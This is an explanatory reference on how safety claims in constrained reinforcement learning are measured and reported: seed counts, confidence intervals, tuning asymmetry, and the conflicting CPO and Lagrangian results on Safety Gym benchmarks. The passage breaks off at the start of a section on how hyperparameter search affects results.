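# Reporting standards for safety claims in reinforcement learning research

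## What a safety claim in reinforcement learning says

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains software agents to earn a high reward while keeping a separately measured harm below a stated limit. In a typical paper, researchers propose a new training method, compare it with older ones on simulated tasks, and use a table of reward and harm to support the conclusion that it is safe. Reporting standards are rules about what researchers must disclose, and when, so that others can judge such a conclusion. Medicine has used them for clinical trials for decades.

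The agent is a program that observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and repeats. It picks actions by a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the total reward from an episode is the return. A training run consists of thousands of episodes, during which a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Before the run, the researcher chooses hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The researcher also picks a seed for the random number generator, which determines the network's initial weights, the layout of each episode and the actions the agent happens to try. Runs with different seeds repeat the same experiment but can produce quite different policies.

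### The constrained problem and its benchmarks

In the benchmark task PointGoal1, a small robot that can turn and drive earns reward for approaching a marked goal and for reaching it. When the robot reaches the goal, the goal moves to a new place. The floor also has circular hazards that do not block the robot. Each time step the robot spends inside a hazard adds a cost of 1, which is counted separately from reward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the episodic cost C is the sum of the step costs, so C = 40 means that the robot spent 40 steps in hazards.

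The formal name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function. The constrained version adds a cost function and a cost limit, d. Layouts vary, and so do the agent's actions, so the return R and the cost C differ from episode to episode. The problem therefore concerns their expected values:

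maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

With d = 25, the robot may spend one step in forty inside a hazard, on average.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for counting hazards separately instead of subtracting a penalty for them from the reward, because nobody can check beforehand which penalty corresponds to the wanted level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer can state the requirement directly. The researchers, then at OpenAI, also released Safety Gym, a suite of 18 constrained tasks built from three robots, three kinds of errand and two densities of hazard, with a new random layout in every episode. They left the limit to the designer and used 25 in their own experiments, a figure that has since become a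 convention.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software it depended on lost support. It added robots, tasks with a speed limit, camera input, multi-agent tasks and a library of 16 algorithms whose default settings include a cost limit of 25. Many later comparisons start from those defaults.

Three families of methods recur in these comparisons. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps and ignores cost. Researchers include it to show how much return a policy can earn when harm is not counted.

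Lagrangian methods subtract cost from reward using an adjustable weight λ, so that the agent maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where d is the cost limit. After each round of training, the algorithm adds α(E[C] − d) to λ, where α is a step size, and never lets λ fall below zero. With α = 0.01 and d = 25, a measured average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average of 15 lowers it by 0.1. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the price of breaking the constraint. Researchers add this method to PPO or its predecessor TRPO, which gives PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues warn that a high step size makes λ oscillate, while a low one slows learning.

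Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, is designed to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. Each update considers only policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is acceptable. Those predictions are approximations, and the Safety Gym paper reports that CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all of its tasks, contrary to the original CPO paper.

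### Four claims under one word

An author who calls a method safe may mean any of four things, and they need different evidence.

The most common claim is that the trained policy stays within the cost limit on average. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, counts a policy as safe when its cost averages less than 25 over 128 evaluation episodes. Fresh episodes run after training show how one policy behaves, but an average of 24 with a margin of error from 18 to 30 doesn't establish that even this policy meets the limit. A claim about a method also covers the next policy someone trains with it. As evidence for that claim, each training run counts as one observation, however many episodes are used to evaluate the resulting policy.

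A much stronger claim is that no episode exceeds the limit, and an average cannot support it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within the limit, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. Supporting the stronger claim requires counting violations over many episodes, and even a count of zero does not rule them out in future episodes. If each episode breaks the limit with probability p, the probability of no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p consistent with no violations at 95% confidence, which is about 3% after 100 episodes and 0.3% after 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to training runs. If ten seeds all produce compliant policies, the failure rate among future runs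 could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

To claim that an agent never violates a safety constraint, an author needs a proof or a mechanism outside the policy that blocks unsafe actions. Some applications need this guarantee. Kushwaha and colleagues mention robot arms, where exceeding a torque limit even once can cause irreversible damage. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven ways of writing a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They divide them into constraints on an average and constraints that must hold with probability one, and they note that the stricter kind usually reduces return.

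Papers that aim for the strict kind of safety also report results differently. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an episode as safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint, and reports each method's largest violation in 10,000 episodes. *SB-TRPO* (2025) measures the share of episodes with zero cost. Under either standard, a robot that spends 20 steps of each episode in hazards fails every episode, even though it stays below the average limit.

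Both claims so far concern the finished policy. Someone who wants to train a physical robot also needs to know whether training itself was safe. Ray and colleagues proposed measuring this with the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps. A limit of d = 25 over 1,000-step episodes corresponds to a rate of 0.025. Their Point robots trained for ten million steps, so a run exactly at that rate still includes 250,000 steps inside hazards. Ray and colleagues concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

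A table of final results doesn't show whether a method exceeded the cost limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods on CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task. All four met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. Their measure adds up only the cost above the limit, and it uses costs from evaluation episodes. Ray and colleagues had asked for costs from the agent's actual experience, including exploration, which are a better record of damage during learning.

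The last claim is that a method is safer than its rivals. Supporting it requires the same tasks, limit and number of training steps for every method, comparable tuning, and enough seeds to tell a difference from noise. It also requires reporting the return. On the hardest navigation task for Safety-Gymnasium's four-legged robot, Ji and colleagues measured a cost of zero for seven of the eight constrained methods they tested. None of those seven had a return above 0.1, while unconstrained PPO reached 42. A robot that accomplishes nothing can easily avoid hazards, so Ray and colleagues ranked methods by a dominance rule that considers both return and cost rate. Any agent that meets the limit beats any agent that does not. Between two agents that meet it, one wins only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, so it may not produce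 a single winner.

### Between the experiment and the table

Published results can conflict on even the simplest of the four claims. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of d = 25, Ji and colleagues report an average cost of 22.9 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which passes, and 27.4 for CPO, which narrowly fails. On the same task with the same limit, Tetteh and Fleming measured 47 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which fails, and 19 for CPO, which passes, though CPO's return was only 2.9, compared with 20.5 in the earlier table. Differences in implementation, training length or evaluation could each explain the reversal, but a reader can't tell which from these figures alone.

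Authors make many such choices between running the experiments and printing the table, including how many seeds to run, which runs to count, and which checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) to report. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used three seeds on its easy driving task, five on the medium one and ten on the hard one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* chose one checkpoint per seed based on ten episodes and then tested it on 1,000, which keeps selection separate from measurement. That separation is lost when an author reports the best checkpoint's score on the same episodes used to select it.

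Differences in tuning can also affect a comparison. *SB-TRPO* runs the older methods at the Safety-Gymnasium library's defaults, except for changing the cost limit from 25 to 0, but uses a light grid search to tune the new method's one novel parameter. The paper discloses this and uses a single value for all tasks, which limits the advantage. In CRAX, lowering one general PPO setting, unrelated to safety, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. This put them above a rival that had been ahead.

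The choice of tasks also affects the figures. On two of CRAX's eight easiest-level tasks, even PPO, which does not account for cost, ends within the limit, so including them raises every method's percentage of "safe" tasks. Researchers can also change the limit. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) raised its limit from 0 to 0.1 on several tasks because agents trained at 0 learned nothing useful, and applied the change to old and new methods alike. The metric can also vary, and may be the mean, the worst episodes, the share of clean episodes or the cost rate during training.

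All of these papers disclose what was done, and most of the choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the outcome can be misled. Suppose that a method's true average cost is 30, which is over the limit, and that the costs of single training runs are normally distributed around 30 with a standard deviation of 8. A researcher tries five settings that make no difference, runs each once, and reports the lowest cost. The lowest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the reported cost averages 20.7. A rival method with identical properties gets one run at its default settings and scores 30 on average. The results table then shows one method as safe and the other as unsafe, although they are equally safe. Every number in the table is a real measurement, but rerunning the winning method with new seeds would bring its average cost back to about 30.

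Results can be biased even if nobody wants a false one. The inventor of a new method looks for a bug when the method does badly, but not when a baseline does badly, because that is what the inventor expected. Each decision has a respectable reason at the time. The bias arises because researchers choose which decisions to keep partly by looking at the results, and a reader who does not know that there were five attempts cannot correct for them.

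Clinical researchers have the same problem, and the terms for dealing with it come from their field. A preregistration is a public, time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis, which researchers file before they collect the data. It includes a primary outcome, the one measurement readers should use to judge the study. For the robot, this could be the mean episodic cost of the last checkpoint on PointGoal1 over ten listed seeds. Analyses that test a preregistered claim are confirmatory, and those that look for new claims are exploratory.

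Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those named in advance without saying so. For example, an author might promise to report the mean cost, find that it is 27, and report the share of episodes within the limit instead. The COMPare project audited leading medical journals for this practice.

A reporting checklist sets out the items that every report of a study must state. CONSORT is the one for randomised trials. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports its seed counts in a reproducibility checklist in its appendix, including ten seeds for the hard driving task. Only a dated plan could show whether the authors settled on ten before or after seeing the first results.

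## Random seeds: identical agents that look different

Two groups of training runs that differ only in their random seeds can look like two different algorithms. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. They trained it ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-legged body learns to run, and changed only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return during training. The two curves were far apart. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. In a paper comparing a new method with an old one, that result would pass for proof of an improvement.

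A small p-value usually counts as evidence that two groups come from different sources, but these ten runs all came from the same source, so the result is a false alarm. Henderson and colleagues averaged the t-test over the whole training curve instead of applying it once to the final returns. (A single test of five runs against five with t = −9.09 would give a p-value near 0.00002.) There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the paper presents one of them. Even the most extreme split is a 1-in-126 event, or 0.8%, when judged only against the other 125, so the smaller published p-value depends on the t-test's assumption that returns follow a bell curve. The experiment shows that an average over five seeds can mislead, but it can't estimate how often that happens because it covers one split of one algorithm on one task.

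Many papers of the time averaged their results over fewer than five seeds, and some reported only the best few of a larger number of runs. Henderson and colleagues cited examples of both. Their own comparisons show how little a few runs can establish. On Walker2d, a walking task, the algorithm ACKTR scored 44% higher than another algorithm, DDPG, but the 95% interval ran from 81% lower to 112% higher.

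The driving tests in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* compare PPO-Lagrangian with a variant that earns extra reward when an image-recognition model classifies the scene as safe. On the hardest level, with ten seeds per method, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4% with the variant, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. In a safe RL version of the split-runs experiment, the researchers also trained a second set of agents with the same effective configuration as the first. The two sets differed by 7 to 8 points on each of the three levels, and by 11.5 points on the four seeds that both sets used on the hardest level. Repeating the same method therefore changed the result almost as much as switching to the new one. The 95% interval for the gain, 3.2 to 21.8 points, excludes zero, so the researchers consider the direction of the effect detectable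 but its size imprecise.

The imprecision comes from the variation among the baseline's individual runs on that level, whose average costs ranged from 57 to 357 against a limit of 25. The mean of all ten is 150, but a researcher who happened to use only the three seeds with the lowest costs would have reported 84, and one who used the three with the highest would have reported 250.

### A hundred runs per algorithm

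Measuring how often small samples mislead requires running far more seeds than a normal paper does. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, did this for Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which an agent learns from only two to three hours of play. They trained each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game and scaled the scores so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Then they drew small batches of runs from the pool, as if each batch were a separate paper, and recalculated the headline result 100,000 times.

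That headline result was the median across games of each game's average score, and most earlier papers had based it on three or five runs. It varied so much between batches of runs that Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a dependable median needs 50 to 100 runs. Small batches also biased the median, and the size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. For SPR, one of the five algorithms, the expected median from five runs differed from the 100-run value by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival.

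Since few groups can train 100 agents per game, the paper proposes two tools for drawing more reliable conclusions from a few runs. One is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs of each, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. This prevents one game with exceptionally high scores from dominating the result, which can happen with an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean is also steadier than the median because it uses half the scores.

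The second tool is the stratified bootstrap, which estimates a margin of error. For each game separately, a program draws as many runs as the researcher has, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of the resampled scores and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Three runs of a single game yield only ten distinct resamples, too few to be useful, but three runs of each of 26 games supply 78 scores. When Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm, the intervals were about as reliable as they should be with ten or more runs, but too narrow with three.

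Several published rankings changed or lost their support when reanalyzed with these tools. Two variants of the Rainbow algorithm, DER and OTR, probably belong in the opposite order from the published one. CURL had appeared to beat DER, but its evaluation protocol involved taking a maximum over scores, and DER scored far above CURL's published result when evaluated the same way. On the full-length Atari benchmark, the intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped heavily, although the M-IQN paper had claimed the better median. On a set of six robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one method had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating the method it had supposedly overtaken. Where intervals overlapped, the evidence for the published ranking disappeared, but the overlap doesn't prove that the methods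 are equal or establish a new ranking. Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference itself.

Later work suggests that bootstrap intervals from few seeds deserve less trust. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small tasks, about 334,000 times for each pairing, and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes, the smallest with ten seeds, and counted how often the 95% intervals missed the true value. Under one task weighting, chosen so that no algorithm could win through the weights alone, ten seeds were enough to keep the failure rate within the intended 5%, but only because the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. Under other weightings, the rate fell to 5% only at 50 or 100 seeds. For the plain average over tasks, the paper's text gives 100 seeds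 but the caption to its graph gives 50.

Both figures are well above the ten that satisfied Agarwal and colleagues. Part of the gap probably arises because Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all the algorithms to hold at once, which is a stricter standard. They also kept the extreme runs in the average, arguing that anyone who wants an algorithm to work reliably needs to count the bad runs. Including extreme runs matters even more for cost, since the runs that an interquartile mean discards include the most dangerous ones. Dropping the two lowest and two highest of the ten driving results above lowers the average cost from 150 to 132 and removes the run at 357.

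### Twenty seeds on safe RL tasks

All of that evidence concerns return. The most direct measurement for cost comes from CRAX, a benchmark that Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026. Its eight tasks include reaching goals among hazards, pushing a block, walking under a low ceiling, walking on six legs while keeping certain feet off the ground, and moving a robot arm to a target without touching marked areas. CRAX runs the physics simulation on the same graphics processor that trains the neural network, so it can simulate thousands of copies of a task in parallel. This made it practical to train seven safe RL methods and unconstrained PPO with 20 seeds on every task at the easiest of three difficulty levels, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each.

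Tomilin and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for each final reward and cost score. Across methods, tasks and both types of score, the interval's half-width averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals overlapped for most of training and did not show how the methods ranked.

These percentages determine how far below the limit of 25 a method's measured cost must be to pass. If they held for cost alone, the whole interval would lie below 25 only when the measured cost was under about 13 with two seeds, 18 with three, or 20 with five. Few methods have that much room, and Lagrangian methods in particular tend to settle close to 25, where a small error changes the verdict. Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains beyond five seeds as small on most tasks and used ten in their main comparison. That is reasonable for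 drawing learning curves, but a half-width of 22% is still too wide to decide whether a method with a measured cost of 23 meets the limit.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was around 5% on two of the navigation tasks and around 30% on the three hardest tasks. On some tasks agents occasionally fail to learn anything useful, and a single failure changes that task's average a lot. On the six-legged walking task, the half-width with two seeds was 382%.

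On two tasks, the arm and the block-pushing robot, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 differed from them. A confidence interval can't reveal this problem, because its width is calculated from the same few runs. Suppose that one run in five produces an unsafe policy. Three seeds will all come out safe 51% of the time (0.8³), and the paper will then show a low average cost with a small error bar. With 20 seeds, the chance of missing the problem is about 1%.

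### From seeds to a verdict

Three calculations show how this variation affects a safety claim. They use the earlier assumption that the costs of single runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8. This spread is realistic, because on the racing task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the standard deviation across seeds was between 4 and 16 for all but one of the constrained methods.

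The old habit of reporting only the best runs makes a method look safer than it is. If a researcher trains ten agents and keeps the best five, those five lie on average 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12 standard deviations on the favourable side of the true mean, an average of 0.74. Lower cost is better, so with a standard deviation of 8, the selection lowers the reported cost by 0.74 × 8, or 5.9. A method with a true average cost of 30 then appears in the table at 24.1 and passes the cost limit. The error bar also shrinks by about a third, because the best five runs vary less than five random ones.

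The second calculation uses every run. The method's true average cost is 27, slightly over the limit of 25, and a researcher calls it safe if the average over all seeds is below 25. The average of n seeds has a standard error of 8/√n, which is 4.6 for three seeds. The limit is then 0.43 standard errors below the true mean, so if the average is normally distributed, the method passes 33% of the time. The last column of the table is for a researcher who makes three attempts, for example with three small changes to the method that don't affect its cost.

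| Seeds per attempt | Standard error | Declared safe in one attempt | Declared safe at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 33% | 70% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 29% | 64% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 21% | 52% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 13% | 35% |
| 44 | 1.2 | 5% | 14% |

Adding seeds reduces the error slowly, and a few repeated attempts can cancel the benefit. Three attempts with 20 seeds each are slightly more likely to produce a false verdict than one attempt with three seeds.

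A stricter rule would call a method safe only when the whole 95% interval lies below the limit. Under the same assumptions, the chance of wrongly calling a method safe in a single attempt is then at most 2.5% for any number of seeds, but with fewer seeds, more safe methods fail the test. With 20 seeds, the half-width is about 3.7, so the measured average has to be below 21.3, and a method with a true average of 21 passes only about half the time. With three seeds, the half-width is typically around 20, and hardly any method that does useful work would pass.

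The third calculation gives the number of seeds needed to show that one method is better than another:

n ≈ 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here n is the number of seeds for each method, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the formula to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. The standard deviation between runs was about five percentage points of accuracy. Detecting a gain of five points therefore takes 16 seeds per method, three points takes 44, and two points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed. Verma then applied the formula to earlier claims in the project and retracted the claim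 that a compressed number format did not reduce quality, because it rested on a single seed.

For safe RL with σ = 8, detecting a difference of 10 in average cost takes about ten seeds per method, a difference of 5 about 40, and a difference of 2 about 250. For the driving comparison, the researchers used ten seeds per method, slightly fewer than the 12 to 14 the formula gives if the true gain was the measured 12.2 points. If the true gain was half the measured one, they would have needed about 50. Three seeds per method can hardly settle any comparison. The six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a test that compares the actual grouping with all the others cannot give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, even if every run of the new method beats every run of the old one. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* states this limit for its own three-seed comparisons and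 draws no conclusion from them.

### The cost of more seeds

The usual objection is that so many runs take too much computing. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of processor time under the standard protocol. Jordan and colleagues estimate that making the intervals in typical papers reliable would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking will often require too much computing to be practical, and that researchers should rely more on small controlled experiments that show why an algorithm works.

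For simulated robots, CRAX has weakened this objection. On three tasks found in both benchmarks, CRAX ran 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium on the test hardware. It reached between 340,000 and about a million simulation steps per second, while Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 3,000 to 20,000. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks on one GPU and estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. One PPO run of 500 million steps on the robot-arm task took 13 minutes. At that speed, 20 seeds take a little over four hours and 100 seeds take less than a day.

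CRAX's scores are not comparable with older Safety-Gymnasium results because its physics engine lacks some types of collision and its navigation tasks are harder than the originals. Its speed also doesn't carry over to driving simulators such as the one in the vision–language study, or to physical robots, which can't run a thousand trials in parallel.

When more runs would take too much compute, researchers can reduce the variation between runs instead. In one of Verma's comparisons, training with the compressed number format cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about seven. Testing each policy on more episodes also helps. If the standard deviation is 8 between seeds and 30 between single episodes, testing on ten episodes gives an apparent spread between seeds of 12.4, and testing on 100 lowers it to 8.5. Further episodes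 reduce it very little, because the remaining spread comes from training.

In a study that used 4,222 hours, a run on the hardest driving level took 4.7 hours for the baseline and 5.8 hours for the new method. Going from ten seeds to 20 for both on that level would have added about 105 hours. Researchers can also divide the same budget differently. The study used 99 runs on the racing task to train eleven methods on three levels with three seeds each. Those runs could have given three methods 33 seeds each on a single level.

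## How CPO and its baseline changed places: unequal tuning

More seeds make an average more precise, but they don't correct for one method having better hyperparameters than another. Tuning asymmetry arises when researchers search longer or more carefully for good settings for one method than for its rivals. It is one possible reason why results for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) disagree. CPO kept closer to the cost limit than a Lagrangian baseline did in 2017, but it did much worse than two Lagrangian methods in 2019.

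### The 2017 comparison

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots in two environments. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. They trained a point-like robot and a four-legged "ant" in both environments and a humanoid only in Circle, for a total of five tasks. They ran each method with five seeds on the point robot's tasks and ten on the others.

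The baseline, primal-dual optimization, is a Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update as CPO, so it closely resembles what later papers call TRPO-Lagrangian. The baseline and CPO differ in how they set the weight on cost. The baseline adjusts its weight from one round to the next by the Lagrangian rule described earlier, whose step size the paper calls a learning rate. CPO instead calculates a new weight at every update from its current estimates of how that update would change reward and cost.

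CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on all five tasks. The baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but overshot or overcorrected before then. On the ant's Circle task, the baseline's cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than its weight could adjust.

Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates for the baseline, 0.001 and 0.01, and used 0.01 throughout because it did better. On the point robot's tasks they also tried a starting weight of 1,000 instead of zero, which kept the cost down but could reduce the return substantially. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 for a setting that controls how much the estimated cost of an action depends on events many steps later. The more complex robots took unsafe steps at 1, so those robots trained with 0.5.

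Two values against three is only a slight imbalance, and all methods shared the same general settings. Shared settings can still favour one method if researchers choose them to suit it. The paper describes the three-value search by its effect on "the algorithm", presumably CPO, and reports no separate search for the baseline. Both winning values also lie at the edge of the range tried, which is normally a reason to extend the search, because the best value may lie further out.

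On four of the five tasks, the researchers scored the methods on a padded version of the cost. A small neural network, the failure predictor, estimated the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The training program multiplied this probability by a coefficient and added the result to the cost of the current step. The padding is never negative, so an agent that keeps the padded cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it. In a separate test on the real cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the predictor, and the predictor made up for almost all of CPO's errors. The paper doesn't report a matching test for the baseline.

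### The reversal in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues ran CPO and two Lagrangian methods on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds per task. Since returns and costs differ greatly between tasks, they normalised each result by PPO's, which ignores cost. The normalised return is a method's return divided by PPO's. The normalised violation is the method's excess cost over the limit divided by PPO's excess, or zero if the method stays within the limit. The cost rate covers all of training.

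| Method | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

On a task where PPO's average cost is 65, which is 40 over the limit of 25, a violation of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 49, and a violation of 0.018 to a cost of 25.7. CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but the same paper ranks any agent that keeps the limit above any agent that breaks it.

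A difference in what the two papers measured cannot fully explain their conflicting results. The original complaint about the baseline concerned its behaviour during training, but CPO's cost rate over the whole of training, shown in the last column, was also more than twice that of the Lagrangian methods.

### Rival explanations

Ray and colleagues attribute the contradiction to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than the ones in the 2017 paper.

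The results for each robot give this some support. CPO is a constrained form of TRPO, so TRPO's violation shows how much excess CPO had to remove. With the Point robot, CPO's normalised violation was 0.353 against TRPO's 0.975, a reduction of about 64%. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, it was 1.065 against 1.513, a reduction of only 30%, and CPO exceeded the limit by more than PPO did. But the difficulty of controlling the robot can't be the whole reason, because CPO also exceeded the limit with the Point robot, although it had tracked the limit almost exactly with a point-like robot in 2017. The Point tasks were harder, with a new random layout in every episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, compared with 15 to 65 steps for the point robot in 2017.

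The Doggo results also make the Lagrangian methods look better than they were. With Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing, so these agents complied mostly by achieving very little. With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return and had a violation of only 0.014, which is much better evidence for the method.

Approximation error is plausible because CPO's guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update the expected cost is at most

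d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any single state, from switching to the new policy's actions. With the paper's values, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the permitted excess is about 5,600ε. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the guarantee rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.03. The practical algorithm also replaces this update with a simpler approximation. CPO's failures in Safety Gym are therefore compatible with the theorem.

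Noise in the cost estimates may have made the errors worse. For the Point and Car robots, each Safety Gym update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. On the point robot's Circle task in 2017, each update used 50,000 steps, or at least 770 short episodes. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the average cost is 5.5 with 30 episodes and 1.1 with 770. CPO depends on the latest estimate at every update, whereas a Lagrangian weight accumulates estimates over many updates. Random errors in the weight therefore partly cancel, and a cost that stays above the limit keeps raising the weight until the cost comes down to the limit. But small samples alone do not explain the failure, because CPO roughly kept to the limit on the humanoid in 2017 with only 50 episodes per update.

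Ray and colleagues also left out the failure predictor. It made a modest difference in the 2017 tests, which suggests that restoring it would not have closed a gap this large. It might matter more on tasks where CPO's errors are larger, but the Safety Gym experiments did not include CPO with the predictor.

Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and they warn readers not to take the results as the best each class can do. They don't say how many settings they tried for each class. They apparently tuned per class of algorithm, whereas the 2017 settings varied by task. For instance, the predictor's weight was 1 on three tasks and 0.01 on the ant's Gather task. A method that needs different settings on different tasks would be at a disadvantage under the Safety Gym procedure, even if the researchers spent equal effort on every method.

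Favouritism is an unlikely cause, because Joshua Achiam, first author of the CPO paper, is also co-lead author of the Safety Gym paper, which reported a result unfavourable to CPO.

Each result may be correct for its own tasks and settings, so the case does not prove that the 2017 baseline was badly tuned or that Lagrangian methods are better in general. To separate the explanations, someone would have to run both methods on both sets of tasks, with and without the predictor, giving each method the same number of tuning runs. Later comparisons have not settled the order either. The two PointGoal1 tables described at the start of this reference conflict on the order of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

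### Repairing the baseline

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, returned to the fault that the CPO paper had found in its baseline. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, they saw the cost oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks. So the 2017 observation about training was sound, even though the Lagrangian methods had done better than CPO in 2019.

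The oscillation follows from the update rule. In the earlier example, where a cost of 45 raises the weight by 0.2 per round, the weight reaches 5.2 after 26 rounds. When the cost falls back to the limit of 25, the weight is still 5.2, and it declines only after the cost has spent some time below the limit. The agent therefore becomes too cautious, then the weight drops and the cost climbs again.

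Engineers call a controller of this kind integral control, because it responds to the sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues added the two other standard terms of a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller:

λ = K_P(C − d) + K_I · (running sum of C − d) + K_D · (latest rise in C)

Here C is the measured cost and d is the limit, and neither λ nor the running sum can go below zero. With K_P = 0.25, a cost 20 above the limit adds 5 to the weight immediately, and this contribution disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The last term responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

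They then varied K_I, the equivalent of the old learning rate, by a factor of more than 1,000 on four tasks, averaging four runs at each value. With the ordinary method on one Doggo task, raising K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but the return eventually fell. Adding the proportional term reduced violations over most of the range on all four tasks.

This matters for the 2017 baseline, whose learning rate was the higher of two values only tenfold apart. A still higher rate might have made the baseline steadier, perhaps with a lower return. The numbers do not apply directly because the tasks and underlying algorithms differ.

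Stooke and colleagues tuned the new terms by hand, and their main experiments compare their method with the ordinary Lagrangian method, not with CPO. Tuning three gains gives more chances of hitting a lucky setting than tuning one. Plotting results for the whole range of K_I reduces this worry by showing that the improvement does not depend on a single value.

### What a search does to the result

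Unequal tuning distorts a comparison in two ways that need different remedies. The first is luck, as in the earlier example of a researcher who tried five settings that made no difference and kept the best result.

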